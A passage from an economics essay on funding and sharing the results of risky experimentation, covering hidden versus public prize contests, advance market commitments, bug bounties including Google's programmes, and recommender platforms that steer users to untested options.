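The difference between the two contests is near its largest at a cost of 0.102. At a cost of 0.09, one contestant would still be willing to try alone after two failures, and the public contest would find a feasible project 84% to 88% of the time. Below 0.075, the two contests do equally well.

### When hiding and sharing is best

The general model has *N* contestants who can work at any moment until a deadline, and no discounting. Write *w* for the prize, *c* for the cost of work, λ for the rate of successes, *p*₀ for the starting belief, and κ for the chance that a contestant who works for the whole contest fails even though the project is feasible. In the public winner-takes-all contest, work ends when

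$$\frac{p_0\kappa^N}{p_0\kappa^N + 1 - p_0} = \frac{c}{\lambda w}$$

In the hidden contest with equal shares, it ends when

$$\frac{1-\kappa^N}{N(1-\kappa)} \cdot \frac{p_0\kappa}{p_0\kappa + 1 - p_0} = \frac{c}{\lambda w}$$

A contestant's belief reflects the failures of all *N* contestants in the public contest, but only the contestant's own failures in the hidden one. This strengthens the incentive to experiment in the hidden contest, while the first fraction, the expected share of the prize, weakens it.

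With two contestants, Halac and colleagues prove that hiding successes and sharing the prize is best exactly when λ*w*/2 is greater than *c*, that is, when a contestant who knew the rival had succeeded would still work for half the prize. With more contestants, the same design is best whenever λ*w*/*N* is at least *c*. For smaller prizes, it is often best to announce nothing until a certain number of contestants have succeeded, and then to announce that they have. These results cover contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one and everyone hears the same announcements. If everybody knows that the project is feasible, or if one contestant's failure is not evidence about another's chances, the public winner-takes-all contest is best.

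In the shared project, work costs 0.5 a year and a success is worth 50 in total to the five firms. A public winner-takes-all prize of 50 leads contestants to stop when their belief in the project falls to 1/20, the efficient stopping point. Suppose instead that the firms can raise only 20 and invite five outside laboratories to compete. The table applies the two equations, without discounting.

| | Public, first takes all | Hidden, equal shares |
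|---|---|---|
| Work before everyone gives up (firm-years) | 9.7 | 17.9 |
| Chance of finding a good project | 86% | 97% |
| Average work done (firm-years) | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Value to the five firms after paying the prize | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| Value to the five laboratories | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The hidden contest is better for the firms but worse for the firms and laboratories together, because it more than doubles the work. The extra discoveries would justify the extra work only if a success were worth more than about 72. Halac and colleagues accordingly recommend that a planner who counts the contestants' costs use a hidden contest only if a success is worth much more than the available prize. They contrast their result with Moroni's finding that full disclosure is best for a payer without a budget limit.

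The laboratories have no reason to break the secrecy. With a prize of 20, a laboratory that told its rivals about a success would only encourage them to keep working for a share.

Many projects consist of several steps, and rivals may be at different stages. News that a rival has made progress shows that the project is feasible, but it also discourages those who have fallen behind. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) find that the timing of this news strongly affects both the chance of success and how long it takes, and that the payer can release the news by giving awards for intermediate steps.

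Patent rules involve a similar choice. Until 2013, the United States gave patents to the first person to invent something. It now gives them to the first to file. Halac and colleagues liken first-to-file to a public winner-takes-all contest, because inventors file immediately and filing discloses the invention. Under the old rule, inventors could delay filing and often settled disputes by sharing rights. The old rule may therefore have kept more inventors working, though the new one costs less to administer.

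### A laboratory test

In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) had 56 people in Anchorage make decisions in the two-period game under all four combinations of rules. The prize was $40, and a subject who passed up an attempt received $6 instead. An attempt meant drawing a poker chip from a bag, and a green chip was a success. The bag had an 80% chance of being the good one, in which 5% to 100% of the chips were green, depending on the task. The theory predicts that the public winner-takes-all contest will bring more second attempts than the hidden shared one when that share is 25%, and fewer when it is 75%.

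At 75%, the share of subjects who tried again was 60 percentage points higher after a failure in the hidden shared contest than after both players had failed in the public winner-takes-all contest. At 25%, the difference was not statistically significant. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that the hidden shared contest encourages the most innovation, over a wider range of cases than the theory predicts. But the evidence at 25% is weak, because subjects had little reason to behave differently in the two contests. In their experiment, a risk-neutral subject gains only 6 cents by trying again in the public contest and loses only 14 cents by doing so in the hidden one.

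At 75%, hiding results raised second attempts by about 43 points even in the winner-takes-all contests, although in theory subjects should quit whether or not results are hidden. They seem to have underestimated the chance that the prize had already been won. This mistake benefits whoever funds the prize, but contestants with more experience or more money at stake might not make it. Sharing the prize as well added another 16 points. Every subject saw the hidden shared contest first, which may have influenced their later choices, though they could go back and revise them.

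### The longitude prize and the vaccine commitment

The best-known innovation prize is the large one that Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 offered for a precise way to determine a ship's longitude at sea. The Act also set up a Board of Longitude, which made progress payments to inventors. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) studies the inventors of marine chronometers, the clocks sailors used to find longitude. It argues that the prize attracted key inventors, the progress payments helped finance their research, and patents, which the Act did not forbid, led them to disclose their designs. An earlier version (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of the progress payments did not systematically affect how many inventors entered or how many patents they took out. Because inventors could also receive progress payments and patents, it is hard to say how much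 the prize alone achieved.

In an advance market commitment, funders promise to top up the price of a future product if it meets set requirements and its maker keeps the price close to the cost of production. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, describe it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Firms competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. A firm that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million needed, secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a bonus on its first doses.

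Tying the money to capacity mattered because, with a bonus on every dose instead, a single supplier could have collected the whole fund with a small factory, only more slowly. The price was generous to encourage firms to take part. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better choice than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that firms would refuse.

Three vaccines qualified, and by 2020 more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of this the commitment caused. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international alliance bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

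A pneumococcal vaccine for rich countries already existed in 2007, and vaccines for the strains common in poorer countries were in late-stage trials. The commitment mainly encouraged firms to build factories, so it is weak evidence on whether such a promise would get firms to run trials that each would rather leave to a rival. The longitude prize was for a problem much further from being solved, but Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that people misunderstand even that case, and that prizes are better at producing refinements than breakthroughs.

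### When a grant or contract works better

*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a payer who can state the problem should ask two more questions. The table shows which kinds of funding it considers best to start with.

| Can the payer describe a successful solution? | Can it identify capable people in advance? | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
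| Yes | No | Prize for meeting a target, milestone payments, advance market commitment, payment per unit |
| Yes | Yes | Purchase contract, project grant, loan |
| No | Yes | Research contract, joint venture, managed research programme |
| No | No | Prize for the best entry |

A prize for success requires that both sides can check whether the target has been met. "Improve pandemic preparedness" is too vague, but a vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two named groups of coronavirus might be specific enough. If the target is vague, the payer can claim that the contestant fell short and refuse to pay, and contestants who foresee this will hold back. Clancy and colleagues give the example of AI safety, a problem that a government may recognize without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like.

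Even with a clear target, guaranteed demand may not be enough if the science isn't ready. In 2007, the United States required fuel suppliers to blend in rising amounts of biofuel. Producers of corn ethanol, a mature technology, met their targets through 2022. Producers of ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants fell so far short that regulators repeatedly cut their targets.

Contestants also have to finance years of work before they are paid, usually at higher interest rates than a government pays, so a prize can exclude able people who lack money. Milestone payments and loans ease this problem, and grants avoid it. A grant-maker can also steer teams towards different approaches, whereas contestants may all rely on the same scientific assumption and fail together.

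Secrecy conflicts most sharply with the aim of learning from one another. If the shared project is impossible, the five laboratories in the public contest find out and stop after 9.7 firm-years, while those in the hidden contest each have to find out separately and use 17.9 firm-years in total. Hiding results from users to keep them trying an untested option involves a similar trade-off. A prize also gives failed contestants no reason to report what went wrong, so a funder who wants that information has to pay for it separately.

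## Bounties for discovered failures

The five firms in the running example learn from failure only gradually, but many real tests look for one specific defect, such as a dangerous side effect or a security flaw in software. One report of such a defect can save every other user a large loss, but the finder has nothing to sell and no claim to a prize for success. A bounty, a payment for reporting a failure, gives people a reason to look for the defect and to tell others.

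Without a bounty, firms may profit more by keeping their failures secret. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms with two lines of research. Each gains while its rival pursues a dead end, so neither reveals the dead ends it finds. The firms repeat each other's failures and also abandon the risky project too early. But Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, in *Rewarding Failure*, show that publishing failures leads firms to free-ride by starting their own research later. Secrecy prevents this delay, but firms then duplicate each other's failures.

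### How large the bounty must be

Suppose the five firms all use the same component, which may have a hidden flaw. A test costs 1 and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, and knowing about the flaw saves each firm 10. A single firm expects to gain 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from the test, so it doesn't run it, although the five together would expect to gain 2.5.

With a bounty *B* for reporting the flaw, a firm expects 0.05 × (10 + *B*) from the test, which covers the cost once *B* reaches 10. That is enough for a firm that is sure nobody else will test. A firm that expects a neighbour to test can gain 0.5 by waiting, so the bounty has to reach 20 before testing is as attractive. An outsider who doesn't use the component also needs 20, because the bounty is all he gets.

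The discovery is worth 40 to the other four firms together, so they can pay a bounty of up to 40 without being worse off. A bounty of 40 also leads a firm to run all the tests that are worth running for the group. The chance of finding a flaw falls as people search the easy places, and a test is worth running for the group as long as that chance is at least 2%. A firm offered 10 stops when the chance falls below 5%, a firm offered 20 stops at 3.3%, and a firm offered 40 continues down to 2%.

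For the original test, a bounty of 10 costs the payer 0.5 on average, the same as a subsidy of 0.5 per test. As with a prize, the payer doesn't have to check that the test took place, but the firm carries the risk, since 19 out of 20 tests earn no bounty.

Now suppose the firms compete for customers, and each rival that runs into the flaw loses business worth 4 to the finder. Keeping quiet is then worth 16 to the finder, which also saves 10 by avoiding the flaw itself. The firm would run the test without any bounty, because 0.05 × 26 = 1.3, but it would tell nobody. If all five firms tested in secret, they would spend 5 in total to learn what a single published test could show them all for 1. A bounty of 10 would no longer be enough to get the flaw reported, and the minimum would be 16. If customers would also blame the firm that reports the flaw, the bounty would have to cover that loss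 too.

Four rivals could each pay 4 towards a bounty of 16 to save 10 each. But a firm that refuses to pay still learns of the flaw once the report is public, so the fund has the same free-riding problem as the industry body that hires a laboratory. Guerra and colleagues also consider a "negative patent", an exclusive right over knowledge that something doesn't work, which would let the finder charge the other firms directly. A court would probably struggle to enforce this right, since a firm that avoids a dead end leaves no evidence that it did.

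### Paying the people who work on the project

The person best placed to find a flaw in a project often depends on it for income. Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018), in *When and How to Reward Bad News*, study an agent who earns a wage while he divides his time between looking for proof that a project works and proof that it doesn't. The payer watches him and dismisses him if the belief that the project is good falls below a cutoff.

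If the bounty for finding a flaw is worth less to the agent than his job, he puts off looking for flaws. Once belief in the project has fallen to the cutoff, he looks for flaws only to keep his job. Finding none raises the belief slightly, which offsets the slight drop from searching for success without finding it, so he searches for flaws just enough to hold the belief at the cutoff. If both searches are equally fast, he spends half his time on each.

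Suppose the agent's wage is 0.5 a year, which is worth 5 today at the usual discount rate. Kuvalekar and Ravi prove that the payer should offer either nothing for bad news or 5, the same as for good news. For less than 5, the agent would rather keep the job than report bad news, and offering more than 5 gains the payer nothing. Offering 5 for bad news can make sense for a promising project but not for a doubtful one, because a doubtful project will probably fail and the payer will owe the money.

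Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov's *Rewarding success and failure* (2026) gives a different reason to pay after failure. In its model, an agent tests whether production will be cheap and then produces regardless of the results. "Failure" here means that the tests didn't show that production will be cheap. The payer must cover the agent's expected production cost but can't see how hard he tests or how optimistic he was at the start.

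Suppose production costs 100 if the project is good and 200 if it is bad. A test costs the agent 1 and reveals a good project 80% of the time. An optimist thinks the project has a 50% chance of being good, a pessimist thinks 30%, and the payer wants two tests from the optimist and one from the pessimist. If all these tests fail, the optimist's expected production cost is 196 and the pessimist's is 192. By the paper's formulas, the cheapest contracts that make each agent test leave the pessimist an expected profit of 22. If he poses as an optimist and secretly skips the second test, his expected profit is 27, partly because the payer may pay him 196 for work he expects to cost 192.

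The payer therefore has to add about 5 to the pessimist's expected profit. A success bonus that did this would be worth 8 to an optimist, who is more likely to succeed. The optimist prefers his own contract by only 5.4, so he would switch, and raising his bonus to keep him would again tempt the pessimist to take the optimist's contract. If the payer instead adds 5 to the pessimist's pay whether he succeeds or fails, the increase is worth 5 to either agent, and both keep their own contracts.

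Khalil and colleagues prove that paying for failure is worthwhile when tests are accurate and each type of agent would otherwise pose as the other. Only the pessimist receives this payment, and only after the last test has failed. He still earns more for a success. When tests are weak and costly, the reward needed to keep agents testing is so large that neither type gains by posing as the other, so the payer rewards only success. The pessimist may also have to run more tests than is efficient, because further failures bring the two agents' cost estimates closer together.

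The payment after failure sorts agents rather than buying information, so the result doesn't directly support bounties. An earlier model, *Learning from failures* (2019), does report that its main results also hold when the agent is searching for bad news.

### What software bounties have bought

Software companies have the longest experience with bounties for failures. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), the browser company Netscape pioneered them in 1995, but their benefits remain hard to quantify. Many large technology companies, including companies that build AI systems, now pay outsiders who report security flaws.

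These programmes show whether paying people brings in reports, but they are weaker evidence about free-riding, because the company that pays usually owns the product and gets most of the benefit.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's programmes, provides the best evidence on payments. In 2023 Google paid 632 people in 68 countries. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. The table compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July.

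| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found per month | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Average reward | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Flaws per month with exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Average reward for those | $5,064 | $13,017 |
| Flaws per month in two programmes without an increase | 14.9 | 16.5 |

Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The increase works out to about $11,500 for each additional flaw, because Google also paid the higher rates for flaws it would have heard about anyway. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive products rose by three a month, and Wang and colleagues find their strongest evidence of a causal effect there. Their tests for a jump in the total number of flaws in July 2024 are inconclusive.

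The number of newcomers didn't rise, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals move to where the pay is best, while people who come across a flaw by accident need only enough to make writing it up worthwhile.

A bounty programme yields fewer discoveries over time. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied rewards paid by 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations. Weekly discoveries fell roughly in proportion to time to the power of −0.4, so a typical programme received about a quarter as many in its 32nd week as in its first. Rewards rose for later finds, but too slowly to make up for the falling chance of making one. Maillart and colleagues estimate that a researcher's expected payoff from a tenth find in the same programme is about a third of that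 from the first.

Researchers respond by moving to new programmes. In the simplest of the article's regressions, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports for every existing one. Recruiting more researchers works better than retaining current ones, since a programme with twice as many researchers finds slightly more than twice as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person has a particular set of skills, which soon stops turning up new flaws in the same piece of software. They advise companies to keep recruiting new people and to publicise major updates, where new flaws are likely.

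Exploit brokers buy flaws for customers who want to keep them secret and use them before anyone fixes them. Wang and colleagues report that brokers offer orders of magnitude more than company programmes, though only for a much narrower set of flaws. If a broker offers 30 for the flaw in the five firms' component, a bounty of 20 won't get the report. The firms can afford to pay up to 50, the full value of the discovery to them when an outsider makes it, and more if a secret buyer would do them more harm than the flaw itself.

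Maillart and colleagues also suggest competing on convenience, with quick and predictable payment. They compare this to how Apple drew music listeners away from piracy with cheap, easy downloads. No one knows how many researchers would switch to a broker.

### False reports, lost tests and late news

A bounty for flaws also rewards reports of things that only look like flaws, and AI lets people write such reports with almost no effort. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, citing a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had complained in March about reports of invented and trivial flaws. That year its own AI agents were also finding real flaws that people had missed (Keverenge 2026, *Google praised AI for finding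 bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

Suppose it costs 0.5 to check a report about the five firms' component. If one report in 20 is real, checking costs 10 for each real flaw. If one in 100 is real, it costs 50, which is the full value of the discovery to the five firms. A refundable deposit of 0.5 would shift this cost to the senders of false reports, though it might also deter beginners. Requiring a working demonstration of the flaw would make false reports harder to produce. Google already adjusts its rewards for how usable a flaw is and how good the report is. Cheap AI testing also weakens the case for a bounty, because a firm would gain from running the test without any payment if it cost 0.4 instead of 1.

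People who can create flaws can also collect bounties for reporting them. Kuvalekar and Ravi mention fabricated bad news and sabotage but leave both out of their model. One safeguard is to pay nothing to the people who built the product, but this excludes those who know it best. For them, a payment no larger than the value of their job is safer than a large bounty. Trivial flaws are easier to handle, because the payer can tie the reward to the damage a flaw could do. When Google tripled its top reward, it left the reward for the lowest tier unchanged. The share of medium-tier flaws then halved, which suggests that researchers moved to more important ones.

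Bounties may also replace tests a company would have run itself. If its own engineers would soon have found half of the reported flaws, the company pays two rewards for each additional flaw found. Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether the valuable flaws in Google's programme differ from those its internal processes would have caught. A company could limit this overlap by offering bounties only after it finishes internal testing and by paying nothing for flaws already on file.

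A company could also hire the best outsiders, as Uber set out to do through its 2016 programme. Maillart and colleagues expect this to backfire, because people who don't expect a job offer will lose interest and a permanent team lacks the variety of a changing crowd. The productive newcomers at Google make hiring look more attractive, but the data cover only their first six months, when the HackerOne figures suggest they would find the most anyway.

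*On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, summarizes a labour-market study that recommends invitation-only programmes, rewards that rise with each valid report, and grants to talented researchers even if they find nothing. The firm objects that this is hardly different from hiring a consultancy to audit the code. The grants also bring back the problem of checking that the researchers did the work.

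Rewards that rise over time can delay reports. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment in which the reward grows until somebody reports a flaw, and only the first to report it gets paid. If the reward is 20 and grows by 4 a year, a finder who waits loses only 2 a year in interest at the usual discount rate, so he waits if nobody else is looking. If others would find the same flaw at a rate of 0.2 a year, he also loses an expected 4 a year by waiting, so he reports it immediately. A rising reward therefore avoids this delay only when several people are searching. With few searchers, the payer does better with a reward that starts at a set amount and falls if the report comes late.

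Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, study people who delay trying a new technology to learn from others. They find that a planner who wants to speed up adoption should publish bad news immediately and hold back good news for a while. This fits laws that require prompt reports of fatal failures.

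## Steering users to untested options

Most of the experimenters discussed so far work on one option for months or years. Many untested options instead depend on people who choose once and move on, such as a driver picking a route or a patient picking a surgeon. They won't get to use what their choice reveals, so they have little reason to go first. A platform that collects everyone's results can't order them to try an untested option, and often can't pay them to, but it can decide what to tell them. Economists call the problem of getting people to try such options incentivized exploration.

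Publishing every result can stop the learning. In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) (Ilan Kremer, not the Kremer of the vaccine commitment) mention a court order that made the Israeli government publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly preferred to go abroad, and the operation virtually ceased in Israel.

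### Two roads

Suppose a navigation app serves drivers who arrive one at a time and each make one trip. The main road is worth 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. The side road is worth 2 with probability 25% and 0 otherwise. Each road's value is the same for every driver and never changes, and one trip reveals it. On average the main road is worth 0.6 and the side road 0.5, so the first driver takes the main road.

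If the app publishes the result and the main road was good, nobody ever tries the side road, because a certain payoff of 1 is better than an average payoff of 0.5. The drivers therefore miss a 25% chance of doubling the payoff of everyone who comes later.

Now suppose the app only names a road. If the main road turned out worthless, it sends the second driver to the side road, as an honest adviser would. If the main road turned out good, it still sends him to the side road with probability *q*. He knows this rule but not the result, so he can't tell whether he is exploring or benefiting from the first driver's bad luck. When the app names the side road, he works out that the main road would be worth, on average,

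$$\frac{0.6q}{0.4+0.6q}$$

He follows the advice as long as this is no more than 0.5, so *q* can be as high as 2/3. The second driver therefore tries the side road with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80%, compared with 40% under full disclosure.

In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2024) derives the general formula. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average values of the main road and the side road, *v* the main road's value when it is good, and *S* the share of drivers whom the app can send to the side road. Those drivers must expect no more than $m_2$ from the main road, while the others know it is worth *v*. The two groups together must average $m_1$, so $S m_2 + (1-S)v = m_1$, and

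$$S = \frac{v - m_1}{v - m_2}$$

The third driver is easier to persuade. In half of the cases in which the app recommends the side road to him, the second driver has already found it better. Weighted by probability, he gains 0.3 from those cases and loses 0.1 from the cases in which he is the first to try it. The app can therefore send him down the side road whenever it is still untested, and after his trip both roads have been tested.

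| Driver | Average payoff with no information | With full disclosure | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fourth and later | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Compared with full disclosure, steering leaves the second driver 0.20 worse off and every driver from the fourth on 0.15 better off, so the drivers as a group gain overall once the fifth has driven.

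In the model of Kremer and colleagues, payoffs can take any value in a range. Under the best policy, the second user explores if the familiar option's payoff was low, the third if it was somewhat higher, and so on, because users give up least by exploring when the familiar option is poor. In their example, the second user's chance of exploring rises from 1/6 under full disclosure to 1/3, and exploration ends with the sixth user. (The article gives the fourth, but its own condition implies the sixth.) The number of explorers stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive, so the average loss per user, compared with a planner who could give orders, approaches zero as more users arrive.

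It also helps if users don't know their place in line. If the second and third drivers can't tell which of them came first, the app can always send the earlier one to the side road. A driver who follows the advice loses 0.10 on average if he is second and gains 0.35 if he is third.

Steering fails when the familiar option is certain to be worth at least as much as users expect from the untested one. If the main road were certain to be worth at least 0.55, no result could make the side road look better, so every driver would know that advice to take the side road was exploration.

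### Over-recommending a new film

People learn about a film or a drug gradually, whereas one trip reveals everything about a road. Che and Hörner (2017) study gradual learning in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*. Suppose watching a film takes time that a viewer values at 0.5, and the film is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Viewers think it has a 40% chance of being good, so none of them would watch it unprompted. Through its own research, the platform identifies a good film a quarter of the time and never mistakes a bad one for a good one.

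The platform then knows that the film is good with probability 10%. With probability 30% the film is good but the platform doesn't know it, and with probability 60% the film is bad. The platform recommends the film to everyone if it knows the film is good, and to a share α of viewers if it doesn't. Che and Hörner call these unfounded recommendations spam. A viewer who receives a recommendation puts the chance that the film is good at

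$$\frac{0.1 + 0.3\alpha}{0.1 + 0.9\alpha}$$

which falls to 0.5 when α is 1/3. If the platform spams more than a third of its viewers, they all ignore its recommendations, including the genuine ones. Spam costs the person who follows it 1/6 on average, and the discoveries justify this if later viewers outnumber the first ones.

The limit changes over time. Write $p_0$ for the viewers' starting belief, *c* for the cost of watching and *p* for the platform's belief when it has had no good news. The largest share it can spam is

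$$\frac{(1-c)(p_0-p)}{(1-p_0)(c-p)}$$

With these numbers the share is zero on the day of release, 1/3 when the platform's belief has fallen to 1/3, and 56% when it has fallen to 0.2. The share grows because viewers think it increasingly likely that good news has arrived. The platform stops spamming at the same belief as a planner would, so steering corrects the amount of experimentation, unlike punishment and deadlines in the five-firm example. Learning is still slower than it should be.

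A platform with no research of its own and no eager fans has no credibility, so it can never begin steering users to untested options. Che and Hörner give the example of the music service Pandora, which does its own research by hiring musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. Users who follow any advice without question can also get the process started. With public ratings, everyone sees when a rating first appears, so the platform has to begin its campaign at a random moment, and learning is slower on average than with private recommendations.

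### What the incentives cost

Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, allow for several options and noisy results. Their policies are Bayesian incentive-compatible, which means that a user who knows the rule and updates his beliefs correctly does best by following the recommendation. They define the lost payoff as the difference between what users get and what they would have got if everyone had always chosen the best option. As the number of users grows, this loss grows about as slowly as it would if the platform could give orders. Having to persuade users adds a fixed amount to the loss, which depends only on their starting beliefs.

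That fixed loss can be very large. One simple general method is to hide a few exploratory recommendations among many honest ones. Under a safe rule in Slivkins's survey, the app could use about one recommendation in 15 to explore, or one in 600 if the main road had only a 1% chance of being bad. The loss can also grow exponentially with the number of options.

Most of the difficulty lies in the first few trials. According to *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, Sellke and Slivkins proved that users want to follow the recommendations of unmodified Thompson sampling once the platform has a modest number of results for each option. This standard learning rule picks each option with the probability that it is the best. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) extends the approach beyond small sets of options, and *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*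 (2026) drops the assumption that the platform knows what users believe at the start.

### Paying users instead

*Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) models a platform that can pay short-sighted users to try options they would otherwise avoid, and studies how much it must spend to reach a given total payoff. Its examples include funding agencies that want scientists to take on riskier research.

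In the road example, an app that publishes everything has to pay the second driver 0.5 to try the side road when the main road is good, or 0.3 on average. An app that hides the result can send him there every time for 0.1, because he expects to lose only the difference between the two roads' averages. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a platform with some money should spend all of it on the second user and steer later users without paying them.

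Paying people to try untested options has drawbacks. Che and Hörner note that paying people to stream a film or write a review doesn't guarantee their attention and may attract a biased set of reviewers. Mansour and colleagues point out that paid medical trials appeal more to poorer patients, and that money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

### Will users believe the advice?

The calculations above already assume that users know the rule. The platform only has to hide the results and stick to the rule. It will be tempted to over-recommend, especially if it earns money from every view. Che and Hörner think that a platform can commit to the rule by limiting how many titles it recommends, or by using a slow process such as Pandora's.

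Real users may also be less calculating than the drivers. Slivkins mentions that people may dislike being singled out for exploration, or refuse advice that comes without evidence. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing each user the real results of a set of earlier users that the platform chose in advance. For example, the platform can split early users into groups that see only their own group's results. Some groups will have bad luck with the familiar option and try the other one, and later users can see what all the groups found. Users then need to trust the platform much less, and with many users, learning is still about as efficient as it can be.

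Evidence from practice is thin. Waze, a navigation app, has admitted that it sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no information about that road. This shows that platforms steer users to untested options, but not how far they can go. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on the film site MovieLens about whether recommendations give people information, which steering relies on. A more direct test would be to tell users that some recommendations are exploratory and count how many still follow them.

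Users who hear about results elsewhere are a bigger problem. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing all past results. The familiar option's reward can be anything from 0 to 1, and the untested option has a 40% chance of a reward of 1. If the familiar option's reward is above 0.4, an informed user refuses to explore. The platform can't tell who is informed, so it can't make a recommendation to explore that every user would accept. In this example, messages other than a simple recommendation can still get the untested option tried, but in some other cases no message works.

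### Did the explorers agree to it?

When the main road is good and the app sends the second driver to the side road, it already has the information to predict that he will lose 0.5 on average. Mansour and colleagues answer that he is no worse off than if he had ignored the app. The table confirms that he gets 0.60 whether he follows the app or ignores it, but an honest app would have given him 0.80.

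A better defence is that drivers might accept the rule before they know their place in line. Among ten drivers, the average payoff is 0.87 with steering and 0.78 with full disclosure, so a driver equally likely to be any of the ten should prefer an app that steers. Patients in a blinded clinical trial similarly agree not to know which treatment they get, and Che and Hörner point out that this secrecy is accepted practice. The defence requires the platform to publish its rule and let people opt out, so it doesn't cover a platform that relies on users believing every recommendation is sincere. It is also weaker where a bad result means injury instead of a slow drive.

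### Why the five firms are harder to steer

Steering would work perfectly if one-time users faced the five firms' risky option and saw only advice. At even odds the risky option pays as much on average as the safe one, so an adviser could send every user to it until the adviser's own belief fell to the planner's stopping point. But the five firms see every failure themselves, so at a belief of 0.2 they know that a trial loses money, and a recommendation can't convince them otherwise.

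Hiding firms' results from each other would help only in part, because each firm would still see its own. Firms also stay in the market, so they can wait until the advice rests on more evidence. According to the abstract of Hörner's Microsoft talk, *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, full disclosure may be the best policy when users choose when to ask for advice, or when the adviser can't see their costs. Both conditions probably apply to large firms. Steering also requires secrecy, as the hidden contest for a prize does, so it conflicts with any rule that makes firms publish their results.

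Steering might still work on an industry's smaller users. Chakarov and colleagues show that if a platform can tell who has seen the results, it can advise those users honestly and steer everyone else. A regulator could do the same with a new seed or treatment by being open with the large companies and steering the farmers or doctors who try it once.

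## Requiring firms to publish their results

Many governments limit secrecy through mandated disclosure, a legal duty to publish a trial's results by a set date, whether they are good or bad. Publication shares what one firm has already learned, so other firms don't have to pay to repeat a known failure. It also gives firms less reason to run their own trials, because they will soon be able to read their rivals' results.

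In the running example, every firm sees every result, as it would under a perfect publication law. If the five firms could instead hide everything, even whether they use the risky option, each would run 5.5 firm-years of trials before giving up, or 27.5 in all. If the option is bad, 22 of those only repeat what another firm has found. With publication, the group never runs more than 5.5. A firm's chance of learning that a good option is good is 67% either way, and publication adds only 0.03 to its yearly income. Customers may be worse off with publication, because they need only one firm to discover a good option, and the chance of that falls from 99.6% to 67%.

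### When rivals see the trial but not the result

Rivals can often see that a trial is under way without learning how it went. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study two such firms, which take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option. A success proves that the risky option is better, so a firm that has had one keeps using that option for good. In every equilibrium, the firms run at least as many trials as they would if results were public.

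When firms don't publish their results, each sees its rival's decision to continue as a sign of success. A firm can't tell whether its rival has succeeded or is still searching, so it stays more hopeful than it would if the rival had published its failures. But if both firms continue regardless of their results, neither learns anything from the other's decision, and each firm's own failures eventually make it quit.

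Suppose the safe option pays 1 per round, a good risky option pays 4 half the time, and a bad one pays nothing. Income in the next round is worth three quarters of income now, so learning that the risky option is good is worth 3. The firms initially believe it is good with probability 0.375.

If results are public, the first firm's trial costs it 0.25 and brings it 0.56 on average, so it goes ahead. If that trial fails, the belief falls to 0.23. A second trial would then cost 0.54 and bring the firm that runs it 0.35, so neither firm runs one, even though it would bring the two firms together about 0.75.

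If results are private, the second firm sees that the first has run a trial but not the result, so its belief is still 0.375. It will soon learn the result, because the first firm will continue only if its trial succeeded. The second firm's own trial is therefore useful only if the first firm's failed, which makes it worth 0.28. That still covers the cost of 0.25, so the second firm runs its trial too. The table gives the two firms' combined gain over using only the safe option, with each firm's gain valued at its own first turn.

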